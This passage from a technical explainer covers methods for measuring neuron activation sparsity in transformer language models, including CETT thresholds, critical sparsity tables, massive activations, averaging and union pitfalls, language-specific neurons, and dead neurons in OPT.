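Step 3 adds the vectors before measuring the length, which matters because vectors can cancel. Suppose a layer's four neurons add (3, 0), (0, 4), (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.1), for a total of (3, 4.1). Removing the two weakest takes away only (0, 0.1), so the CETT is about 2%. Removing only the third gives nearly 10%, because the fourth is not in the removed sum to cancel it. Raising the threshold to remove the fourth as well therefore lowers the error. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024) states that the CETT always rises with the threshold, which a binary search requires. With thousands of neurons that is probably close to true, but it isn't guaranteed.

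Zhang and colleagues tried the method on LLaMA-2 7B, a SwiGLU model, with about 131,000 tokens from Wikipedia and other web sources. Most neurons had small output magnitudes and a few had large ones, and the distribution had a similar shape in every layer. Removing the weakest 70% of neurons gave a CETT of about 0.2 and lowered the average score on six benchmarks by about 1%. Removing the weakest 95% lowered it by more than 5%. They also trained four models of 1.3 billion parameters with different activation functions, and in all of them performance began to drop more steeply at a CETT of about 0.2. They therefore suggest 0.2 as a general limit.

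A limit of 0.2 is still a convention, and the number of neurons counted as "active" depends on it. Luo and colleagues instead set the limit by how much it worsens the model's predictions. They require every layer to have the same CETT, which gives each layer its own threshold, and search for the CETT at which perplexity on a validation text rises by 1%. They chose 1% because looser limits noticeably hurt performance. Averaged over ten models, reading comprehension scores fell by 0.3 points at a 1% rise in perplexity, 2.2 points at 5% and 3.6 points at 10%.

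At any given level of sparsity, the CETT method raised perplexity less than keeping a fixed number of neurons per layer or using one threshold for all layers. The zero rule is most reliable in ReLU models, yet in one with 0.8 billion parameters, CETT gave an activation ratio 61% lower than the zero rule did. If the zero rule had counted 20% of the neurons as active, CETT would have counted about 8%. Most of the positive neurons in that model therefore contributed very little.

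### Masking the weakest neurons

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Configurable Foundation Models*, compared activation value and output magnitude as ways of finding neurons that a model can do without. They tested two gated models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, on seven types of chat data, including code, mathematics, translation and general knowledge, with 1,000 examples of each. For every token and layer, they ranked the neurons by each measure, set the weakest ones to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text.

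Ranking neurons by activation value, meaning the product, made it possible to mask about 70% of them with almost no loss. Ranking by output magnitude raised this to about 80%. The two rankings differ only in that the second includes the length of the output vector, so this length helps identify which neurons matter. In a Llama-3-8B layer, which has 14,336 neurons, the extra ten percentage points are about 1,400 neurons.

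In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues report a very different result for the same model family. On PIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday physical situations, Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost a lot of accuracy with fewer than 20% of their neurons off. The older ReLU model OPT-6.7B lost less than 5% with more than 60% off. Performance also dropped sharply when the models had to write out answers to TruthfulQA questions. Llama-3-8B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell from 26.5 with all units active to 15.0 with 90% active. The score was higher with 70% active, at 18.7, so the scores are noisy.

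Several differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Song and colleagues recorded the output of the activation function, which in Llama is the gate value, not the product of the gate and up values, so a neuron with a small gate value and a large up value would be among the first they removed. They also switched off attention heads in the Llama test. Xiao and colleagues scored predictions on existing text, where each token follows a correct context, while a model writing its own answer has to continue from any mistakes it has made.

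The gate can't fully explain the drop, because Phi-2 has plain feed-forward layers and its TruthfulQA score still fell from 33.9 to 24.3 when Song and colleagues masked only feed-forward neurons, leaving 80% of them active. Neurons with small activations can evidently matter for some outputs, so a claim that 70% or 80% of neurons are dispensable is supported only for the test that produced it.

### Critical sparsity

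Szatkowski and colleagues measured how much sparsity models tolerate in different parts of the gated layer. They used a **top-p rule**, which is based on the smallest-set measure described above. For each token, the rule keeps the fewest values whose absolute values add up to at least a share *p* of the total for the whole vector. It sets the rest to zero, so a lower *p* removes more values. They applied the same *p* in every layer, measured the average share of zeros, and tested the model on nine tasks covering science questions, common sense, reading and trivia.

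**Critical sparsity** is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance. The rule selects a new set of values for each token, so a neuron it removes on one token may be among the most important on the next.

The table gives critical sparsity, in percent, for some of the pretrained models.

| Model | Products | Gate values | Up values | Layer input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
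| Gemma3 1B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma3 12B | 69.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemma3 27B | 74.1 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2 | 39.6 | 43.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 54.1 |

The products tolerated the most sparsity in every model. The gate values, which researchers normally use to count active neurons, tolerated far less. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 28% of the gate values could be set to zero, compared with 52% of the products. In most of these models, the gate values tolerated no more sparsity than the up values or the layer's input, neither of which has passed through an activation function. A small gate value is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is inactive.

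These percentages reflect both how unevenly activity is spread across neurons and how much error the model can tolerate, so they are not the share of neurons that are close to zero. If a vector's values followed a bell curve centered on zero, the smaller half of them by magnitude would hold only about 20% of the total magnitude. A model that could tolerate losing a fifth of the total would then reach a critical sparsity of 50% without any special concentration of activity.

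That distinction helps in interpreting the trend with model size. Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity generally rises with size, most clearly in Gemma3, although Qwen2.5 3B has a higher critical sparsity than the 7B and 32B versions. Luo and colleagues found only a weak link to size. As the models they trained grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the share of active neurons fell by 2.7 percentage points in SiLU models and rose by 1.7 points in ReLU models. Their models were much smaller and had similar proportions, while Szatkowski and colleagues compared released models of up to 32 billion parameters that differed in proportions and training.

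In Zhang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2, the relation between the share of neurons removed and the error in the layer's output was similar from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so by that measure the larger SwiGLU models did not have a noticeably longer tail of weak neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models kept their accuracy with a smaller share of the total magnitude (a lower *p*). Part of the trend may therefore also come from larger models tolerating more error, and not from activity being concentrated in fewer neurons.

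Critical sparsity also varied by task. Models tended to tolerate more sparsity on tasks where they were more accurate, but the pattern was loose. In LLaDA-8B, which writes by gradually filling in masked text, critical sparsity ranged from about half on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to more than three-quarters on PIQA. It also differed after further training. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 62% for products, ten percentage points more than the pretrained version. A threshold that is harmless on one set of texts may therefore remove neurons that matter for another.

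### Very large activations on a few tokens

Some tokens produce values far outside the normal range, called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) documents them in many model families, including LLaMA, Mistral, Phi and Falcon. The term usually refers to values in the running vector. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), for instance, divides the largest absolute entry in each block's output vector by the median one. But these values come from feed-forward layers, so they affect neuron measurements too.

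*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) uses sequences of five random tokens to trace massive activations in Llama 3.2 1B to the second block's feed-forward layer. In the example it plots, only the first token has a spike. The token's meaning seems to matter little. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), almost any token triggers a spike in nearly all the models tested if it comes first, and the other tokens that usually have spikes are delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. LLaMA2-70B is a partial exception, with massive activations on number tokens such as "0" and "2".

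*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports spikes with values hundreds or even thousands of times those of other tokens. In the layer where the spike begins, the first token differs most from the rest at all three feed-forward projections, so the neurons themselves take on unusual values. This doesn't require gating, since *Bug or Feature²* (2026) finds similar spikes inside plain feed-forward layers, where they originate in the first projection.

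A single spike can dominate an average. Suppose a layer's mean absolute activation is 0.1 on ordinary tokens and 100 on the first token. The average is then about 1.1 over a prompt of 100 tokens and about 5.1 over a prompt of 20 tokens. The shorter prompt's average is more than four times as high, although the activations on its ordinary tokens are the same. Leaving out the first token removes most of the problem, but line breaks and full stops can also cause it, for example if one prompt contains a formatted document and the other a single question. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) plots the largest activations both with and without the special token that marks the start of a text. The same comparison would be an easy way to check any average of neuron activity.

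A single very large value distorts measures of concentration in a different way, by making the other active neurons count for almost nothing. If one more neuron in case A of the ten-neuron example jumps from zero to 50, the mean rises from 0.1 to 5.1, but the participation ratio falls from 5 to 1.04, even though the five original neurons are as active as before. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains the unusually high sparsity in some layers of Gemma3 27B. If the outlier is large enough, the computer's limited precision can even drop the smallest values from the total, so that the top-p rule sets them to zero when *p* is 1. A rule that keeps every value above a fixed fraction of the largest one would be even more sensitive to outliers, and in Szatkowski and colleagues' tests it did worse than top-p in some settings.

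### Differences of scale and what z-scores remove

Typical output magnitude also differs between layers. In LLaMA-2 7B, Zhang and colleagues found that the average grew steadily with depth, so a raw average over the whole model mostly reflects its later layers. The running vector tends to grow with depth too, and LayerNorm rescales it before each block uses it. An addition of the same length has less effect on a long vector than on a short one, so later layers with larger outputs don't necessarily do more. Dividing a layer's output magnitude by the length of the running vector gives a fairer comparison.

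Even models with the same architecture can end up with different activation scales after training, so a mean of 0.3 in one model and 0.2 in another are hard to compare directly. Participation ratios don't depend on overall scale, but they should be divided by N when the layers have different widths.

Another common remedy is the **z-score**, which expresses each value relative to that neuron's usual behaviour:

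z = (a − μ) / σ

A neuron's z-score is its activation minus its mean μ over a set of texts, divided by its standard deviation σ. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) z-scored every neuron over all samples, then took the mean absolute value over the tokens of each sample, to group neurons in Qwen2.5 models by the kinds of text that activate them. Without the z-score, neurons with a naturally large range would have dominated the groups.

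Z-scoring removes a neuron's usual level and the size of its normal fluctuations. A neuron that varies between 4 and 6 becomes indistinguishable from one that varies between 0.04 and 0.06, although the first may add a hundred times as much to the output. A z-score measures how unusual a neuron's activity is for that neuron, which can differ sharply from how strong the activity is. Suppose a neuron averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a token where its activation is zero, it contributes nothing to the output, but its z-score is −6. If neurons are ranked by the absolute value of their z-scores, this one will appear to be among the most active in the layer.

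The method also removes most differences between layers. Over the texts used to compute μ and σ, every neuron has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so its mean absolute z-score will be near 0.8 if its values roughly follow a bell curve. Early and late layers would therefore appear almost equally active on those texts, however large their original activations were. For the same reason, a study that compares two conditions has to compute μ and σ from one shared set of texts. If researchers computed them separately for prompts with and without a document, they would subtract the difference in average activity they were looking for.

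Spikes also distort z-scores, because they inflate σ. If a neuron has a standard deviation of 1 over a thousand ordinary tokens and then reaches 1,000 on one more token, its standard deviation rises to about 32. Its ordinary fluctuations shrink to about 0.03 in the z-scored data, which can hide a real difference between two texts. It is therefore safer to exclude the first token and other spike tokens before computing μ and σ, or to use the median and a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect.

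## Combining measurements over tokens, texts and layers

An activation ratio covers one token in one layer, so a 32-layer model that writes a 100-token answer produces 3,200 ratios, and a study with a thousand such answers has over three million. Researchers usually combine these into one number per layer or one for the whole model. The method they use can change which of two conditions looks more active.

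### From tokens to a dataset

The usual order of averaging is token, response, dataset, layer, model. For a response *r* of T tokens, the mean ratio in layer *l* is

R_l(r) = (R_l(token 1) + R_l(token 2) + … + R_l(token T)) / T

The average of R_l(r) over all responses is the dataset's ratio for that layer. The gap between two conditions, A and B, is

ΔR_l = (average of R_l(r) over A) − (average of R_l(r) over B)

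Huang and colleagues use these formulas, taking answers that contradict a retrieved passage as condition A and answers that agree with it as condition B. One then averages over the layers to get a single ratio for the model, giving wider layers more weight if the widths differ.

Suppose the first of two conditions has two responses, one of 10 tokens with a mean ratio of 0.30 and one of 90 tokens with a mean ratio of 0.20. Averaging the two response means gives 0.25, but averaging over all 100 tokens gives 0.21 because 90 of them come from the longer response. If every response in the second condition has a mean ratio of 0.23, the first condition is more active than the second when responses are weighted equally, and less active when tokens are.

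Mu and colleagues average over every token the model generates across the dataset, so longer outputs count for more. This suits a study of how much computation the model uses. Huang and colleagues average within each response first, so a one-word answer counts as much as a paragraph, which suits a study of answers. The two methods can therefore give different results on the same recordings.

Averaging activation values before counting causes a different problem. If a neuron's gate values on three tokens are −0.2, −0.2 and 1.0, the neuron is active on one token in three, but a count based on its mean of 0.2 treats it as active. With SiLU, this error mostly inflates the count, because gate values can't fall below about −0.28 but have no upper limit, so one large value can outweigh many negative ones. Averaging first can also inflate the participation ratio. If two tokens each activate a single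 neuron equally strongly, but a different neuron each time, each token has a participation ratio of 1, while the average of the two activation vectors has a ratio of 2.

### Averages and unions

Instead of averaging, a researcher can count the neurons that are active on at least one token of a text. This set is the **union** of the sets active on each token. If every neuron has the same probability *p* of being active on each token, and tokens are independent, the expected share in the union after T tokens is

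U = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

| Share active on each token | Tokens | Share active at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 5 | 79% |
| 27% | 10 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |

Mu and colleagues found about 27% of neurons active per token in Qwen-14B. At that level, an answer of ten tokens would already activate nearly every neuron at least once, so the union of active neurons across tokens would be almost the same size as for an answer of two hundred. At 0.1% per token, the union grows almost in proportion to length at first, so a text twice as long would seem to use nearly twice as much of the network. In both cases, the average share of neurons active per token stays the same as the text gets longer.

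Real tokens are not independent, and overlap between the sets of neurons they activate slows the growth of the union. For example, in a layer of four neurons and a text of four tokens, if the same single neuron is active on every token, the average ratio and the union are both 0.25. If each token activates a different single neuron, the average is still 0.25 but the union is 1.

In trained models, the sets of neurons active on different tokens can overlap a lot. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports that in OPT-6.7B, a ReLU model, about 97% of neurons are inactive on a given token. If activity were independent across tokens, only about 1% of neurons would still be unused after 150 tokens, but on text from Wikipedia about 50% were. Some of this difference may be unrelated to the particular text, because the formula also assumes that all neurons are active equally often. If many neurons in a layer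 are rarely active on any text, many would also remain unused after 150 tokens.

Dong, Chen and Chi (2024), in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, found evidence that the overlap is partly specific to each text. They rescaled each token's activation vector to length one and looked for the neurons with the largest values. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, tokens in the same text largely shared these neurons, but different texts shared few of them in most layers, unless the researchers selected a large part of the layer. They could also choose half of the neurons based on the prompt alone and generate the answer using only those. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, Llama 2 13B scored 79.2 with either half or all of its neurons.

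The overlap weakens over long texts. In *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) studied models that write long chains of reasoning and found that neurons chosen from the prompt no longer suited the text thousands of tokens later. Important neurons tended to become active again at a median interval of about 20 tokens.

Overlap also differs between models. *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) reports that in BLOOMZ-7B, fewer than 0.8% of inactive neurons stayed inactive on every token of an input. The union of active neurons across the tokens of a single input therefore covers almost the whole layer, even though most neurons are inactive on any given token.

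Unions are comparable only between texts with the same number of tokens. A researcher can cut all texts to the same length, which compares only their openings, or draw the same number of tokens from each at random. Plotting the union against the number of tokens is more informative than either method. The union also depends on how many texts the tokens come from. If each text reuses its own neurons, 1,000 tokens from one document will have a smaller union than ten tokens from each of a hundred documents.

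Text length affects magnitude scores in a similar way. Dong and colleagues score a neuron by squaring its rescaled values, adding them over the tokens and taking the square root, so a steadily active neuron scores higher on a longer text. Kim and colleagues divide this score by the square root of the number of tokens to remove the effect. When they process several texts together, they take each neuron's highest score over the texts, so that a neuron important to only one text still scores highly. Like the size of a union, this maximum never falls as texts are added.

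### How the ranking of layers depends on the level

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer ReLU transformer with 32,768 neurons in each layer on web text. For every layer, they measured the average share of neurons active on one token, the share active at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and the share active at least once in a batch of 16 sequences (8,192 tokens).

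| Layer | Per token (%) | Per sequence (%) | Per batch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first) | 4.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 58.8 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 50.7 | 86.1 |
| 6 (last) | 3.0 | 58.0 | 95.6 |

The first layer has more active neurons per token than the last, but uses only about a seventh as many over a batch. Across all six layers, Wild and Anderson report a correlation of −0.15 between use per token and use per batch, which is weak and based on very few layers. The first layer weakens the correlation because it is low on both measures. The other five layers rank in nearly opposite order on the two measures, and their figures in the table give a correlation of about −0.87.

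The reason is that layers differ in how often they reuse the same neurons. For each neuron that was active at least once in a sequence, Wild and Anderson counted the tokens on which it was active. In the first layer, the median neuron in this group was active on 13.5% of the tokens, and the most frequently active tenth on at least 94.6%. In the fifth layer, the median was 0.5%, or two or three tokens out of 512, and the most frequently active tenth were active on at least 3.7%. The first layer thus uses a small group of neurons repeatedly, while the fifth and sixth each have many neurons that are rarely active.

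A further test suggests that the union over a batch helps separate the neurons these models need from those they can do without. Wild and Anderson stopped one training run after 50,000 of its million steps and found that about 30% of the neurons were inactive throughout a batch. They held these neurons at zero for the rest of training, and the final accuracy was not statistically different. When they held the same share of randomly chosen neurons at zero, performance collapsed.

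The percentages come from small models whose activations can be exactly zero, so they may not carry over to large gated models. The distinction between activity on each token and activity over a whole text still applies there, so anyone who says that one layer "uses more neurons" than another has to specify which they mean.

### Prompt tokens and output tokens

Mu and colleagues count active neurons only on output tokens because, they argue, only activity on those tokens contributes directly to the generated text. They also worried that a count over all tokens would reflect prompt length, which varies greatly in their comparison because some prompts contain one sentence and others contain it in six languages.

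An average over prompt tokens wouldn't rise with prompt length as a union does, but the mix of tokens would change. In a prompt with six versions of a sentence, most of the tokens belong to the added languages, so the comparison would largely be between languages. Restricting the count to outputs avoids this problem.

A count over output tokens also leaves out everything the model does while processing the prompt. If a feed-forward layer adds information about a person when the model processes their name, later tokens can use that information through attention, but the count won't include the neurons that supplied it. This matters for studies of stored knowledge, where the relevant name is usually in the question.

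A model predicts the first token of its answer at the last token of the prompt, then takes that first token as input to predict the second. "Activity on output tokens" could therefore refer to the positions where the model predicts the answer or to those where it processes the answer as input. For a one-word answer, the second definition leaves out the step that produced the answer. Wang and colleagues record only the last input token, because the model makes its prediction there. But one token per example is a small sample, and it may be the same question mark or colon every time.

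Even when only outputs are counted, their length can affect the average. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to have very few active neurons, fewer than 30 out of 5,632 per layer on average. They then ran about a million tokens through it. The number of active neurons was far higher for the first tokens of a sequence, then fell steeply. If the first ten tokens have a ratio of 0.30 and all later ones 0.20, a 10-token text averages 0.30 and a 100-token text 0.21, although their ratios match at every position they share. This effect should be weaker for outputs, because they follow a prompt, but with or without a prompt, one can compare tokens at matching positions, such as the first 20 of each response.

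Activity also varies with the words. In the same model, fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "gov" had some of the lowest counts, and "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" had some of the highest. Two conditions may therefore differ in activity only because they lead to different wording. To rule this out, a researcher can give the model the same answer text in both conditions and record its activity as it processes that text.

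### How often a single neuron is active

A layer's activity on a text forms a table with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, where each entry is one if the neuron is active on that token and zero otherwise. The share of ones in a row is the token's activation ratio. The share of ones in a column is the neuron's **activation probability**, the share of tokens on which it is active. The average activation ratio over all tokens equals the average activation probability over all neurons, because both are the total number of ones divided by the number of entries in the table. This average doesn't show how activity is spread across neurons. It is 20% if every neuron is active on 20% of tokens, and also if a fifth of the neurons are always active and the rest never are.

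*Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) reports both the share of neurons each input activates and how often each neuron is active. It studies transformers so small that the researchers could run them on all 3,125 possible inputs, each a sequence of five tokens. In the version with vectors of length 64, each sequence activated about 15% of the neurons on average. Over all inputs, nearly 10% of the neurons were never active, and more than a quarter were active on at least one token but at most 5% of them.

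Activation probabilities become more useful when researchers compare them between kinds of text. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used them to find neurons that respond mainly to one or two languages. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through a model and counted active neurons with the usual cut-off at zero. The score they computed from the results is the **language activation probability entropy**, or LAPE:

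1. For each neuron, compute the activation probability in every language, p₁, p₂, and so on.
2. Divide each by their sum, so that the new values q₁, q₂, … add up to one.
3. Compute the entropy, −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …).

The entropy is low if the activity is concentrated in a few languages and high if it is spread evenly. Three invented neurons show how it behaves, using natural logarithms:

| Neuron | French | English | Chinese | LAPE |
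|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0.37 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| C | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.37 |

A and C have the same score because step 2 removes the overall level of activity. C is almost never active, even in French. Tang and colleagues therefore select a neuron only if its LAPE score is in the lowest 1% and its activation probability in at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all the probabilities in the model. This second cut-off was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar values of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. In these models, then, it is uncommon for a neuron to be active on more than half of the tokens in a language.

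When Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, the model became worse mainly at predicting the language they had chosen them for. They also tried basing the score on each neuron's mean activation value instead of its probability of being active. This version was less selective. The neurons it chose for Indonesian, for example, also affected Spanish.

Kargaran and colleagues warn that the method depends heavily on its two thresholds. They also had trouble finding neurons specific to languages such as C# and Java, which have much in common with other programming languages. The score is still used, for instance in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). A stricter rule requires a neuron to be active in every sentence of a language. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*,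 used this rule as a baseline and obtained larger sets that overlapped between languages, because a neuron that is active on everything meets the rule for every language. The rule also depends on sample size, since each added sentence can only remove neurons from the set, whereas in a union it can only add them.

### Layer profiles and whole-model totals

A whole-model average can hide changes in individual layers. If the ratio rises by two percentage points in one layer of 32, the average rises by only about 0.06 points. If it also falls by two points in another layer, the average doesn't change.

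A percentage for the whole model can hide large differences between layers. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, or 1% of the model's neurons. The second layer alone had about 7,000, roughly a quarter of its neurons, while layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each and the last four had more than 1,000 each.

A layer profile is therefore more informative, but it should also show spread. *BitSparse* (2026) reports each layer's mean and lowest sparsity over 256 batches. A confidence interval for each layer is the most useful addition when the profile shows a gap between two conditions.

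Computing that interval from individual tokens makes it too narrow, because tokens in the same response share a topic and many of the same words. Suppose a study has 200 responses of 100 tokens, and 10% of the variation in the ratio is between responses. The true standard error of the mean is then about 3.3 times as large as a calculation with 20,000 independent tokens would suggest. Resampling by question avoids the mistake:

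1. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. Keep everything that belongs to a question together, including all its tokens, all layers and its responses under both conditions.
3. Compute the gap in every layer.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the middle 95% of the gaps in each layer as the interval.

If each question appears under both conditions, averaging the within-question differences between the two ratios is better because it removes variation between questions. That isn't possible when the conditions consist of different questions, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Their data come from six question sets in unequal proportions. SearchQA, for example, supplies 44% of the answers that agree with the passage but 20% of those that contradict it. A difference in activity between SearchQA and the other sets would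 therefore appear as a gap between the two kinds of answer. Computing the gap within each set and averaging the six gaps would prevent this.

### Many layers, small effects and separate data

Comparing layers often means running a separate test for each one. With 32 layers, no real effect in any of them and a threshold of p < 0.05, an average of 1.6 layers would pass by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one passing would be 81%. Dividing the threshold by 32 controls the risk of false positives but is often too strict, because each block builds on the running vector from the blocks before it, so neighbouring layers tend to vary together. For the same reason, several adjacent significant layers are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results.

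A permutation test accounts for these links. The researcher shuffles the condition labels between responses (or swaps them within each question, if the data are paired), recomputes the gap in every layer and records the largest. This is repeated a thousand times. An observed gap that exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant even after searching all the layers. For a handful of separate comparisons, standard corrections are enough. Rahmanisa and colleagues compared several ways of amplifying neurons using Tukey's test, which adjusts for the number of pairs compared.

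Large datasets have the opposite problem, because even tiny effects become statistically significant. With the 31,626 labelled answers in Huang and colleagues' dataset, a correlation of about 0.011 between a layer's activation ratio and the label reaches p < 0.05, although it accounts for only about 0.01% of the variation. If ratios had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the average ratios for the two labels would differ by about 0.05 points, or seven or eight neurons in a layer of 14,336. A low p-value shows that such a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it matters to the model's answer. A paper should therefore report the gap in percentage points and compare it with the ordinary variation between responses.

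Choosing the layers with the largest gaps and then reporting those gaps from the same data exaggerates them. Among 32 independent layers with no real difference, the largest gap will on average be about two standard errors above zero. Studies that rank layers by gap and keep the top few, as Huang and colleagues do, need new questions to estimate the true gap in those layers. The data must be split by question, because if tokens from one response were in both halves, the same chance variation would affect both the choice of layers and the estimate of their gaps.

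Researchers who select neurons face the same problem, with hundreds of thousands of candidates instead of 32. Rahmanisa and colleagues identified neurons on one part of a translation dataset and measured perplexity and translation quality on another. Tang and colleagues tested their neurons on Wikipedia text from after September 2022, which also ensured that the models had not seen the text in training.

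## Typical levels of activity from layer to layer

The average activation ratio is about 3% in T5, a ReLU model, and around 30% in some gated SiLU models, so a ratio of 15% would be high for T5 but low for those gated models. A new measurement is best compared with those from models of the same kind and with the ratio an untrained network would give.

### One half before training

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, usually drawn symmetrically around zero. A neuron's pre-activation is then as likely to be negative as positive, so about half of a layer's neurons are active on any token. This share varies little by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points in a layer of 3,072 neurons and 0.4 points in one of 14,336. Li and colleagues found this 50% in T5 at the start of training, and *BitSparse* reports the same for a small GPT-style model.

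Training usually lowers the ratio of active neurons. If a layer's pre-activations are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ratio is Φ(μ/σ). At a ratio of 27%, the mean is 0.61 standard deviations below zero, and at 2.7% it is 1.93 below. A ratio under one half shows that training has pushed most pre-activations below zero, but not that the neurons still active hold knowledge about the text.

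To test whether low activity comes from what a model learns, Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on meaningless data. With random labels on real images, or random pixels in place of images, fewer than 10% of neurons in every layer were active. They then drew new random images and random labels throughout training, so the model never saw the same pair twice and had nothing to learn or memorise. Activity in some middle layers rose to between 10% and 20%, still far below one half.

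They suggest that the first steps of training are responsible, and prove part of this for a simplified network. Suppose the network's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, the target is y, and the loss is

L = ½ ‖a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … − y‖²

The slope of the loss with respect to one activation value is

vᵢ · (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … − y)

At the start of training, the output vectors are random, average to zero and are unrelated to each other and to y. Every term therefore averages to zero except aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive whenever the neuron is active. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it tends to lower active values whatever the data. The proof applies only to the start of training because the output vectors soon depend on the data.

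### T5 and vision transformers

T5-Base has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, each with 3,072 neurons. Li and colleagues trained it to fill in missing stretches of web text and counted the neuron values above zero after ReLU. An average of 2.7% were above zero, or about 83 neurons per layer, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. A vision transformer with layers of the same width averaged 6.3%. In both models, the first few and last few layers were more active than those in between. T5's percentages were nearly the same on new text as on its training text, so a low percentage doesn't indicate that a model has seen a text before.

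Larger models had a lower percentage of active neurons. When Li and colleagues varied only the depth of T5, the percentage fell below 1% in many middle layers of the 32-layer version but in no layer of the shallower versions. When they varied only the width, wider layers had more active neurons, but these made up a smaller percentage of the layer.

To check whether the same few neurons were active on every token, Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens through a pretrained T5 and recorded how often each neuron in the first encoder layer was active. A few were active on about half of the tokens, but 93.5% were active on less than 10%. Every neuron was active at least once, and 99% were active on more than 1% of tokens. The other layers looked similar. Low activity in T5 therefore comes from different neurons being active on different tokens.

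### Dead neurons in OPT

By contrast, in some early layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons were "dead", meaning they were never active on any of the text tested. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) report this in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, which studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, all with ReLU. They ran more than 20 million tokens through each model, from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, program code, court opinions and medical abstracts.

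Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the live neurons were also active least often. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons were active less often.

Dead neurons limit the activation ratio. If 70% of a layer is dead, the ratio can't exceed 30%, and a ratio of 3% means a tenth of the remaining neurons are active. The share of dead neurons is measured over millions of tokens, so it can't be compared directly with the share inactive on one token.

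Many live neurons in the early layers were token detectors, which are active almost only when the current token is one of a small group. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons. One responded to "weather" with and without a capital letter, another to "he", "him" and "himself". More than 80% of the detectors also had output vectors pointing away from the tokens they detect, so they help to remove the current word from the running vector as the model predicts the next one. Their activity shows which word is in the input but does not show that the model is recalling a fact about it.

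Other neurons depended mainly on position. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position, which is how much knowing the position helps predict whether the neuron is active. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons were each active only in certain ranges of positions, and together they covered the whole text. Larger models had weaker patterns of this kind. The cut-off of 0.05 is too high to detect some position effects. A neuron active at exactly the first five of 2,048 positions would score about 0.02, even though its activity depends only on position.

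Because of such neurons, two prompts of different lengths can produce different activity at the answer even if the model treats their content alike.

### Why neurons die

Voita and colleagues explain the dead neurons by the number of concepts each layer has to represent. Early layers deal with shallow patterns, such as particular words. There are few enough of these that single neurons can specialise in them and some neurons are left unused. Later layers represent a much larger range of meanings, so every neuron is in use. This explanation fits the large number of token detectors and the higher number of dead neurons in larger models.

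Some of these neurons may be very rarely active rather than dead. A neuron that responds to one token in 100 million would have about an 82% chance of staying inactive over 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that it would support their account, because such a neuron would be extremely specialised.

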